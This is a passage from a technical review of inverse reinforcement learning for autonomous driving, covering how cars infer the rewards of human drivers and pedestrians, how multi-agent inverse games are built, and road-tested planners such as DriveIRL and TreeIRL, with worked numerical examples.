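An engineer who programs a customer's automated car to optimise a reward inferred from the customer's own driving assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: their own, another participant's, a defensive one and an aggressive one. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was included, and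 disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out jerky steering. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the gap to the car ahead and the distance at which the driver began to brake.

Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own driving, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, remarked that the car had left more room than they would have.

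This gap weakens the case for copying drivers. Suppose a driver's choices at the merge imply w = 0.75, but the same person would want w = 1.5 as a passenger. Holding speed earns 1.25 under the first weight and 0.5 under the second, while yielding earns 1 under both. A car that copies the driver will therefore hold its speed when its passenger wants it to yield. Recording more of this person's driving would only make the estimate of 0.75 more precise, but another car that needs to predict this driver should use that estimate.

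Basu and colleagues' evidence is limited. The effect was clear on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, several students had driven more defensively than any of the other styles offered, and on average the students chose a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator also did not move, so passengers could not feel the car brake or turn.

Later simulator studies mostly found the same. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) finds that only some people preferred a style like their own, while most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. *MAVERIC* (2023) gives people's own driving style a larger role, although the style they preferred was also related to their personality and to how similar the car's driving seemed to theirs. Its system therefore learns a person's style first and then adjusts how aggressive it is.

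Another option is to ask people to compare examples. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis, describes a method in which people see two trajectories at a time and say which they prefer. The method chooses each pair to rule out as many candidate reward weights as possible. People can make such comparisons about a style they would never demonstrate.

### Planning on the assumption that drivers will respond

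A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles may wait a long time to merge, because its predictions leave out the possibility that someone will slow down to make room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, added that possibility. They recorded people driving in a simulator and used IRL to infer a driver's reward, R_H. The automated car has its own reward, R_R. Let x be the current state, u_R the car's planned actions over a short period and u_H the driver's actions. The car then solves one optimisation inside another:

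u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The first line predicts the driver's best response to any plan the car might follow. The second chooses the plan that is best for the car, given that response. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then solves the problem again. Here the driver only responds, as if they already knew what the car was about to do, whereas in a full game they would also try to influence the car.

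To improve a plan, the car must calculate how the driver's response changes with it. At the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

For example, suppose the car moves a fraction n of its width into the driver's lane, and the driver brakes with a fraction b of full force. The driver's reward is −b² − wn(1 − b), so braking is unpleasant but reduces the penalty for closeness. The best response is b = wn/2, and the formula correctly gives its slope as w/2. If the inferred w is 1.34 but the driver's true w is 0.5, a car that moves all the way in will plan on the driver braking at 67% of full force, when the driver will brake at only 25%.

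Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The car had an ordinary driving reward in the control condition, to which the researchers added a term for a particular effect on the person in the other condition. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, straddled two lanes to make them move left or right, and backed up slightly to make them cross a junction first. All three effects were statistically significant, although people did not respond exactly as the model predicted.

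The study shows that a car can influence drivers in this way, but it is weak evidence that the inferred reward was accurate. Most people brake when a car cuts in front of them, so a rough model would have predicted the same result. The tests were also run in a simulator, with one human driver at a time and no physical danger.

The car acts on its prediction of how a driver will respond, which is dangerous when the prediction is wrong. Sadigh's thesis acknowledges that some drivers are more aggressive than the inferred model predicts and would not brake for a merging car. By the time the car can detect that such a driver isn't braking, it may already be partly in their lane. The outer optimisation increases this risk because it searches for plans with a favourable predicted response, and these tend to include plans where the model overestimates how much the driver will yield.

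One remedy is to test the driver first. In the thesis, the car keeps a probability for each of two driver types, attentive and distracted, and updates it after every action:

new P(type) ∝ old P(type) × P(u_H | x, u_R, type)

The planner adds a bonus for actions that should reduce its uncertainty, so the car edges towards the next lane and observes whether the driver reacts. Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. A later account of this work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), describes a car that abandons a merge if the other driver seems distracted.

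The two driver types cover only a small part of how drivers differ, and the researchers created the distracted type by manually lowering the inferred weights on avoiding collisions. Probing also carries some risk, since a driver looking at a phone is the least able to respond safely to a car drifting towards them.

### When people learn how the car behaves

The planner also assumes that a driver responds the same way every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a planner of this kind whose objective was to slow the human driver down. Each person had 36 encounters with the car, divided equally between a motorway, a junction and a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator, and another 45 watched short animations online and chose whether to yield or pass.

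In the early encounters, people tended to give way, which agreed with the 2016 result. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often, and the drivers in the simulator travelled significantly further in each encounter. The exception was the roundabout in the online study, where people had rarely yielded even at the start. Improved driving skill is unlikely to explain the change in the simulator, because the drivers had practised alone until they consistently reached expert-level scores.

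A wrongly inferred reward is not the obvious explanation either, because the participants earned points for progress and for avoiding collisions, and the car's model of them used the same scoring. People changed how they pursued those points once they had learned what the car would do. The car's own reward deducted only 10 points for a collision, while its model of the driver deducted 100, so the car's plan left the human with most of the incentive to avoid a crash.

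Sagheb and colleagues then built planners that model how people adapt. In one study, 11 people crossed paths with a drone 25 times with each of two controllers. With the new controller, which switched unpredictably between giving way early and late, the drone spent significantly less time backing away from people. In another study, 20 people drove alongside a simulated car, with 30 encounters per controller on a motorway and 30 at a junction. The planner that modelled adaptation held people back more than either the original planner or a version of it with random noise added to its actions.

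Sagheb and colleagues count both results as successes because the machines kept their influence. But this may not make anyone safer, because the drone kept its advantage by making people unsure when it would yield, and road users rely on predicting each other.

### Widening predictions when a person departs from the model

A robot can plan without assuming that people will cooperate, and become more cautious when its model predicts their behaviour badly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating β in the Boltzmann formula as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behaviour, rather than how rational the person is. For example, a pedestrian who walks around a spill that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, even though the robot's model of them is wrong.

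The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates it after every observed action:

new P(β) = P(action | state, β) × old P(β) / Σ P(action | state, β′) × old P(β′)

The sum runs over the candidate values β′. Between observations, the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality, so older evidence counts for less. The robot predicts the person's movements by averaging over β, so its predictions widen as low values of β become more probable.

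The merging example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a car uses w = 1.34, treats each half-second of the other driver's motion as a new choice, and allows only two values of β, with an initial probability of 90% on β = 3.

| | If β = 3 | If β = 0.1 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Push, before any observation | 0.2% | 29% | 3% |
| Probability of this β after one Push | 5% | 95% | |
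| Probability of another Push | 0.2% | 29% | 28% |

A single unexpected action raises the predicted chance of another push from 3% to 28%, without any change in w.

Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any planned position where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%, after allowing for the farthest the robot could stray from its planned path. It checks each moment separately, which can underestimate the risk over a whole path, and relies on frequent replanning to correct this.

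The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of β = 0.05 and β = 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further from people than the robots using fixed values and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

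Surprisingly, the robot with the fixed low β also came closer to people in the spill test, so permanent uncertainty in the prediction is not a safe default. The robot may have come closer because a very low β spreads the predicted probability so thinly that few places exceed the 1% limit.

In the hardware demonstration, a small Crazyflie 2.0 quadcopter flew around a person in a room. The measured results all come from the simulated flights, in which the recorded walkers could not react to the robot. Another limitation is that a car has little time to use its new estimate if a driver behaves as predicted until the last half-second.

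### Learning people's biases from data

Lowering β makes a prediction less certain but does not correct it when people err consistently in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take, but a model with only random error gives no way to determine whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. A model in which the student overvalues immediate rewards might imply that they enjoy writing through the night.

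The simulated drivers in *Human irrationality* showed that a known bias can help the inference, but it is hard to find out which bias a person has. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of assuming it. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, taking a map and a reward as input and returning a policy. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrations. Because behaviour alone is not enough to separate goals from biases, they needed a further assumption. In one version of the method, they provided the true reward for some tasks. In the other, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

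The demonstrators in this test were 12 programs, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random errors. The table shows the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the method models the demonstrator | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
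| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network learned from an optimal starting point | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planning calculation, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than either fixed assumption, but without the optimal starting point, the version that knew no rewards scored only 2.6. Shah and colleagues conclude that the error from using a network as a planner outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. The results with the optimal demonstrator support this conclusion, since exact planning scored 98.1 and the network planners scored 86.9 and 88.5. Learning compares better on average because exact planning failed badly with some of the noisy demonstrators.

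The method is far from ready for use with drivers. It needed 8,000 demonstrated policies on small grids, and the version that performed best on average was given the true reward for 7,000 of them. It also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task, but someone who misjudges deadlines may be good at judging gaps in traffic.

### Learning from a driver's interventions

People can also supervise a machine and correct it only when necessary. In the older DAgger method, the learner drives and an expert says what they would have done in every state it visits. This provides data on the learner's own mistakes, but it tires the expert, and people give poor steering corrections when they cannot feel the effect of their steering. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) instead let the expert decide when to take over.

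Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, draws a different lesson from each part of a drive:

1. While the expert leaves the car alone, its actions count as good enough.
2. When the expert takes over, the situation that the car had reached counts as bad.
3. The expert's driving until they hand back control is a nearly optimal way to recover.

The algorithm turns these lessons into constraints on the learner's Q-values, updates the learner and deploys it again. In tests with a human expert on a real and a simulated driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from scratch using a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That figure excludes the time the expert spent watching, which also supplied data.

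This method learns which actions are good enough in the training environment but does not separate out a reward that another planner could use elsewhere, so strictly it is not IRL. It avoids one problem that Basu and colleagues identified, because a passenger who takes over is reacting to how the car drives them, not showing how they would drive. But a passenger may tolerate a lot of driving they dislike before taking over. The method would also count a dangerous action as good enough if the supervisor was looking away when the car took it.

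## Studies of recorded traffic and pedestrians

Researchers cannot ask the drivers and pedestrians in a recording what they wanted, and those people were reacting to one another.

### Why a lone-agent model misreads a driver

Suppose a driver in the motorway lane can yield, for a reward of 1, or hold speed, for a reward of 2 − w × closeness. Closeness is 2 if the car on the ramp pulls in and 0 if it waits. If the driver expects the other car to pull in with probability q, then

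average reward for holding = 2 − 2wq

Drivers in the recordings yield 60% of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives 2wq − 1 = log(0.6/0.4), so wq ≈ 0.70. The data determine the product wq but not w itself.

| Driver's estimate of the chance that the other car pulls in | Inferred w |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 3.5 |

The same braking could come from a fairly relaxed driver who expects to be cut off or from a very cautious driver who does not. A method that treats the other car's recorded path as fixed in effect sets q, the driver's probability of being cut off, to 1 if the other car pulled in and to 0 if it did not. The other car's actual move is a poor guide to what the driver expected, because the car may have pulled in only because the driver yielded.

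### Inverse games

An inverse game is the problem of inferring the rewards of several agents whose choices depend on one another. As *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) explains, the inferred rewards must explain the recorded behaviour as an equilibrium, since no agent optimises in isolation. A typical method starts with a guessed reward for each agent, solves the resulting game, compares the solution with the recordings and adjusts the rewards.

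To solve the game, the engineer must assume something about how the agents' choices fit together. There are three main options:

- **One shared cost.** The agents act as if they were jointly minimising a single cost for the whole group.
- **Simultaneous equilibrium.** Each agent chooses well given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent is Boltzmann-rational and knows the others' probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents follow a common signal, such as a traffic light or a local custom, and nobody gains by ignoring it.
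- **Leader and follower.** One agent moves first and anticipates the other's response, as Sadigh's merging planner did. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023) studies inference in this setting.

The choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow stretch of road together, and each can Go or Wait. Waiting earns 0. Going earns 1 if the other driver waits and 1 − w if both go. In 100 recorded encounters, both drivers went in 4, only the first went in 36, only the second in 36, and both waited in 24.

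| Assumption | Inferred w | Predicted share of encounters where both go |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with Boltzmann noise | 1.7 | 4% |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.5 | 16% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 3.5 | 16% |
| Correlated equilibrium | anywhere from 1.7 to 10 | 4% |
| Leader and follower, with Boltzmann noise | 14 for the leader, 3.2 for the follower | 4% |

The Nash figure follows from each driver going 40% of the time. A driver who mixes two actions must find them equally good, so 1 − 0.4w = 0. In the last row, the follower goes in only 4 of the 40 encounters where the leader goes, which gives 1 − w = log(4/36) and w = 3.2. The leader foresees this, so the leader's average penalty for going is only 0.1w, and explaining why leaders wait so often requires a weight of 14. If the engineer mistakes the leader for the follower, the two weights swap.

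The data are evidence against the Nash and quantal response models, which assume that the drivers choose independently and so predict too many encounters in which both drivers go. The other three models reproduce the recorded rate of 4%, but their weights differ by a factor of up to eight.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) tests two estimators on simulated junctions where each driver goes or waits. The first assumes a correlated equilibrium, and the second assumes that each driver responds Boltzmann-rationally to the other's last action. On 2,000 decisions drawn from a correlated equilibrium, the average error in the weights was 0.017 for the first estimator and 0.043 for the second. When the simulated drivers had nothing to coordinate them, the first no longer fitted well, while the second predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. The paper also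 cites a 2023 study by Kalantari and colleagues, who found that drivers and pedestrians at unsignalised crossings do not behave as a Nash equilibrium predicts.

For encounters that last several seconds, a method must also assume how drivers plan. In an open-loop equilibrium, each driver commits to a whole trajectory in advance. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver follows a rule for reacting to the current situation, so a driver may edge forward to see whether the other gives way. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive separate estimators for these two cases and for groups that act efficiently as a whole. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) reports that a method assuming an open-loop equilibrium was less robust and generalised less well when the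 agents were actually following a feedback equilibrium. According to *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026), one earlier approach needs to observe everything the agents do, which roadside cameras and car sensors rarely allow.

### What joint behaviour leaves open

Even when the equilibrium assumption is correct, the rewards of several agents are more ambiguous than those of a single agent. Suppose that in every recording the first driver goes and the second waits. A Nash equilibrium requires only that the first driver prefers going to waiting when the second waits, and that the second prefers waiting to going when the first goes. It doesn't constrain the first driver's reward when both go and collide, so the recordings are consistent with any value for that reward, even one that makes the collision desirable.

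Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If both always hunt the stag, some of the reward functions consistent with this behaviour create equilibria that the original game lacked. Requiring the rewards to explain every equilibrium of the original game would help, but an observer normally sees only one, and computing even one is intractable in general.

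Noisy choices rule out many of these rewards, because every combination of actions then occurs sometimes. Yet each agent's choice probabilities still reveal only an average over what the others do:

average reward for action a = Σ π(b | s) R(s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions b, and π is the other agent's policy. This is why the braking driver's choices revealed only wq. With five drivers and three actions each, a driver's reward has 243 entries per state, one for each combination of actions, while the driver's policy supplies only three probabilities. The number of samples in Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of combinations.

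The reward is provably identifiable up to a constant if it splits into one term for each player's action and the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Traffic meets neither condition, because the penalty for a collision depends on the combination of actions and both drivers lose.

### One reward per agent

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, build a learning method, MAMQL, around this average. For each agent i, a network learns a Q-value averaged over the other agents' current policies:

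Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, others' actions) ]

Each agent then faces what looks like a single-agent problem, and IQ-Learn can solve it. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run all the agents' current policies in a simulator and store the results.
2. Update each agent's averaged Q-values with the IQ-Learn objective, which gives a new Boltzmann policy.
3. Fit a reward for each combination of actions, so that its average over the other agents' actions matches the reward implied by Q̄ᵢ.

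Haynam and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In Gems, two agents collect some gems alone and others only together. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. In the third, four cars cross a junction, and each receives a reward of 2 for arriving and −4 for colliding.

| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Four-car junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
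| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with everyone's actions as input | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn for each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Multi-agent AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Treating the agents separately failed badly in the kitchen and at the junction. The demonstrators were all trained programs, and MAMQL matched them at the junction but earned little more than half their score in the kitchen. Its inferred rewards were 3 to 300 times closer to the true ones than those of the other methods. However, step 3 constrains only an average, so many rewards would satisfy it, and a regularisation term helps to choose among them.

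### Social value orientation

Another way to simplify the problem is to assume that drivers differ mainly in how much they care about each other. Psychologists call this social value orientation and express it as an angle φ:

driver's utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimate how each human driver weighs their own reward against another driver's while the automated car is moving, and find a Nash equilibrium to predict what everyone will do next. They express this weighting as an angle. At 45° both rewards count equally, and a negative angle means the driver wants the other to do badly. Koev's angle has the same form, but the engineer chooses it.

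A planner can estimate a driver's angle by Bayesian updating. Suppose that holding speed gives the driver a reward of 2 and the merging driver 0, while yielding gives the driver 1 and the merging driver 2. With β = 1, a selfish driver (0°) yields 27% of the time and a driver at 45° yields 67% of the time. If the two angles are equally likely at first, seeing the driver yield once raises the probability that their angle is 45° to 71%. The planner can then rely a little more on this driver to make room.

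In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, including the angle reduced errors in predicted human trajectories by 25%. The evidence comes from simulations and from NGSIM, a public set of recordings of US traffic, and the test data included 92 human merges. The gain is useful for a planner that needs predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the angle measures altruism, because a selfish driver who dislikes close encounters would also yield. In the example, a selfish driver who assigned a penalty of 1.7 to the closeness caused by holding speed would yield exactly as often as the driver at 45°. The two would behave differently if yielding helped the other driver without preventing a close encounter.

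### Personal and shared rewards on a US motorway

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used NGSIM recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 to test whether each driver needs a separate reward function. They picked 100 vehicles at random, half of which changed lanes. For each vehicle, they cut the recording into 50 five-second clips, inferred a reward from 35 of them and tested it on the other 15. They also inferred one shared reward from 150 clips of 20 vehicles.

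The method uses maximum entropy IRL. For each clip, it generates about 30 smooth trajectories with different final speeds and lanes, and normalises the probabilities over these instead of over every possible trajectory. The features include speed, comfort, the gaps in front and behind, and how much the manoeuvre makes other drivers brake. In the main version, neighbouring cars follow their recorded paths but brake if the modelled car gets too close.

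The error measure is the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable predictions.

| Treatment of neighbouring cars | Personal rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| They brake if the modelled car gets too close | 2.07 m | 2.68 m |
| They always follow their recorded paths | 2.15 m | 3.17 m |
| They brake, but the reward ignores this | 2.20 m | 3.41 m |
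| Standard traffic rules predict them during testing | 2.32 m | 2.72 m |

Personal rewards did better throughout, although they lost more accuracy when the model had to predict the neighbours. The version in the second row, which assumes that other drivers do not react, fitted the training clips slightly better than the main version but did worse on the test clips. When neighbours never brake, some reasonable manoeuvres appear to end in crashes, so the algorithm wrongly excludes those manoeuvres from the alternatives the driver could have chosen.

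The results probably overstate how well the rewards generalise. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 five-second clips must overlap, and the test clips share footage with the training clips. The comparison with simpler models is also uneven, because the inferred rewards had three predictions and each simpler model had one. The error was 4.50 metres for standard driving rules and 4.99 metres for constant speed. Huang and colleagues caution that their reward function scores trajectories from a prepared list and may not work as an objective for ordinary reinforcement learning.

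### Pedestrians, drivers and robots

Pedestrians have no lanes, and two people walking towards each other must settle which side to pass on. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning*, modelled the paths of everyone in a scene together. Their probability distribution covers both the discrete choice of passing left or right and the variation within each choice. They fitted it by matching features of observed human paths, as in maximum entropy IRL, and used it to steer a robot among people in an office. The robot includes its own path in the group, so it can plan on people also adjusting their paths to avoid a collision.

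Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, point out that such joint models often depend on computationally intensive random sampling. They fit a single cost function for the whole crowd and assume only that each recording is a local optimum, which small changes to the paths would not improve, so passing on the left and passing on the right can both be local optima. The cost function has four terms: acceleration, departure from the desired velocity, closeness, and a penalty that rises as a predicted collision gets nearer in time.

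Gonon and Billard trained two versions of their model on 22 group recordings from a shopping mall, each 4.8 seconds long, and tested them on 99 recordings from a university campus. The real pedestrians had 2 apparent collisions. One version produced 4 and the other none, compared with 38 for a model in which everyone walked straight on. For the test, they inferred each pedestrian's destination from the later half of the recorded path, which gave the models some information that a robot would not have yet. They also used the cost function to steer a robotic wheelchair between pedestrians. The wheelchair often moved appropriately, but they assessed these runs only qualitatively.

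Assuming a shared reward function is reasonable in a corridor, where everyone wants to pass smoothly. It is harder to justify at a road crossing, where stopping delays the driver by a few seconds but failing to stop can kill the pedestrian. *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) therefore inferred separate rewards for drivers and pedestrians from real encounters. At marked crossings, the important features were pedestrians' pauses, changes in acceleration and time gaps. Elsewhere, distance mattered more, as did whether the driver and pedestrian looked at each other.

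Behaviour also varies by place. *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) applies multi-agent adversarial IRL to encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles in four cities, and finds the most competitive behaviour in Las Vegas and the least in Singapore. Behaviour can also vary within a country. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* cites average headways of 12.6, 13.4 and 36.1 metres for slow merges at three motorway sites in the Netherlands. A car at the first site using a reward inferred at the third would wait for gaps that local drivers seldom leave.

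### Building simulated traffic

Inferred rewards can also help produce realistic traffic for testing other software. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control every road user in a simulator. They used AIRL with drone recordings from two data sets, one with 38,255 trajectories and the other, DeepScenario, with 88,540.

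Their main difficulty was the one that AIRL's unknown constant can cause when trips differ in length. The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, so the average reward is negative, and a simulated driver can stop the losses by crashing. Konstantinidis and colleagues add an offset to every reward and adjust it throughout training:

offset = target average reward − current average reward

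A higher target gives drivers more reason to stay on the road and avoid collisions, but if it is too high, they drive less like the people in the recordings.

The next table gives results from ten-second simulations. "Transferred" means that the researchers trained the policy on DeepScenario, which is mostly German traffic, and tested it on INTERACTION, which covers Germany, China and the USA.

| Model and test data | Position error | Left the road | Collided |
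|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, DeepScenario | 10.7 m | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Behaviour cloning, DeepScenario | 11.9 m | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| AIRL, INTERACTION | 11.7 m | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Behaviour cloning, INTERACTION | 13.4 m | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| AIRL, transferred to INTERACTION | 16.7 m | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Behaviour cloning was almost as accurate as AIRL on position in the first test but crashed about 17 times as often, so position error alone is a poor measure of safety. The transferred AIRL policy still avoided collisions but left the road about eight times as often as the policy trained on INTERACTION.

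Unlike replayed recordings, these simulated drivers react to a test car. Part of their incentive to avoid collisions comes from the offset, which the engineers tuned, so their low collision rate does not show that the algorithm has inferred how much people dislike crashing. The discriminator also scores each action directly, without AIRL's separate term for a transferable reward, so the method produces a policy for simulated traffic, not a reward that another planner could safely adopt.

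### What recordings leave out

Crashes are too rare in recordings to show how strongly people want to avoid them. In the leader-and-follower example, the follower's weight of 3.2 depended on four encounters in which both drivers went. With two such encounters out of 40, the estimate would have been 3.9, and with none it would have had no upper limit. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 because their model was less accurate when it learned the weight. Measurement errors can also outnumber real crashes. About 1.9% of the road users in the DeepScenario test recordings appear to collide, which Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute largely to annotation noise.

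Cameras also fail to record much of what people respond to. Noonan and colleagues found that mutual gaze matters at unmarked crossings, but drone footage doesn't show where a driver is looking. If pedestrians step in front of moving cars after making eye contact with the drivers, a model fitted without gaze data will infer that they put little weight on keeping their distance.

Even with perfect cameras, one problem would remain. The people in the recordings were not reacting to the car that the engineers intend to deploy. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a virtual-reality experiment on whether pedestrians exploit automated cars' tendency to avoid conflict, and people in Sagheb and colleagues' studies learned to take advantage of a predictable machine. The example of the braking driver from the start of the section shows how large the effect could be. If drivers learn that a certain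 model of automated car always waits on the ramp, q falls to 0, and their probability of yielding to it drops from 60% to 27% without any change in w. A car that relied on the recorded 60% when it did decide to merge would overestimate its chance of being let in by a factor of more than two.

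## Tests on public roads and in deployed services

In road tests, unlike in recordings, other drivers can react to the automated car. Safety drivers usually intervene before a collision, so these tests mostly measure takeovers rather than crashes. The most detailed road results for an inferred reward come from Motional, which tests self-driving cars in Las Vegas.

Rosbach and colleagues used IRL to tune a vehicle's planner before Motional did. In *Driving with Style* (2019), they applied maximum entropy IRL to human driving and obtained reward functions that did better than ones an expert had tuned by hand. They measured success by similarity to human driving, which is easier to achieve than safe driving in traffic.

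### DriveIRL: scoring candidate trajectories

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Motional's planner DriveIRL, which works in three steps:

1. Generate 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. Remove any candidate that fails a hand-written safety filter. (The team also tested the planner without this step.)
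3. Score the remaining candidates with a neural network and follow the best one.

The network has about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs are features that engineers chose, including time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, and how abruptly the acceleration changes. It learns from a maximum entropy model restricted to the candidates:

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ), with the sum over the candidates

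Here r is the network's score, and τ* is the candidate closest to what the human driver did. Training is therefore a classification problem in which the network learns to pick τ* from about a hundred candidates.

The training loss for each example is −(1 − P)² log P. The factor (1 − P)² gives more weight to examples that the network predicts badly, which helps when most of the data is uneventful driving. It also changes the inferred reward. In the merging example, this loss would lower w from 1.34 to about 1.10 because the single push gets more weight. The model's probabilities then no longer match how often people take each action, so they are less suitable for prediction, but DriveIRL needs only the ranking of the candidates.

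The choice of τ* also affects safety. Phan-Minh and colleagues discard possibly unsafe candidates before selecting the one closest to the human's trajectory as τ*. When they skipped the filtering, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. The scores therefore depend on a hand-written definition of safety as well as on the demonstrations.

The safety filter assumes that the car ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². It checks that DriveIRL's car could follow the candidate trajectory for one second, then brake at 2.5 m/s² and still keep a gap of 1.5 metres. The filter also limits how quickly braking can increase, so a car at steady speed takes about 0.7 seconds to reach 2.5 m/s². At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car ahead would stop in 32 metres and DriveIRL's car in about 65, so the filter requires a gap of about 35 metres, which is cautious for city traffic.

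The researchers trained DriveIRL on about 556 hours of human driving, excluding lane changes, and tested it on the Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with no such takeovers. The other takeovers were mandatory, in places such as construction zones that the planner was not designed to handle. These distances are too short for a useful estimate of how often the planner fails.

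### TreeIRL: searching for better candidates

DriveIRL can only be as good as its list of candidates. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the candidates brake or accelerate too much for the situation, and that the safety filter sometimes rules out all the rest. TreeIRL replaces the fixed list with a Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that helped AlphaGo win at Go.

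The search plans eight seconds ahead in steps of half a second. At each step, the car can choose one of five rates of change in acceleration, so there are 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible plans. The search explores a small part of this tree by repeating four operations:

1. Starting from the present, follow the most promising action at each step until reaching a situation that the search has not tried.
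2. Add that situation to the tree.
3. Estimate its value by simulating the rest of the eight seconds with a simple car-following rule.
4. Use the result to update the average value of every action on the way there.

The most promising action is the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ⅕ √( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

where Q(s, a) is the action's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has tried any action in that situation, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. After 99 tries in total, an action that the search has tried 9 times gets a bonus of 0.63, and one it has tried 49 times gets 0.28. The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on an action that happened to do well at first.

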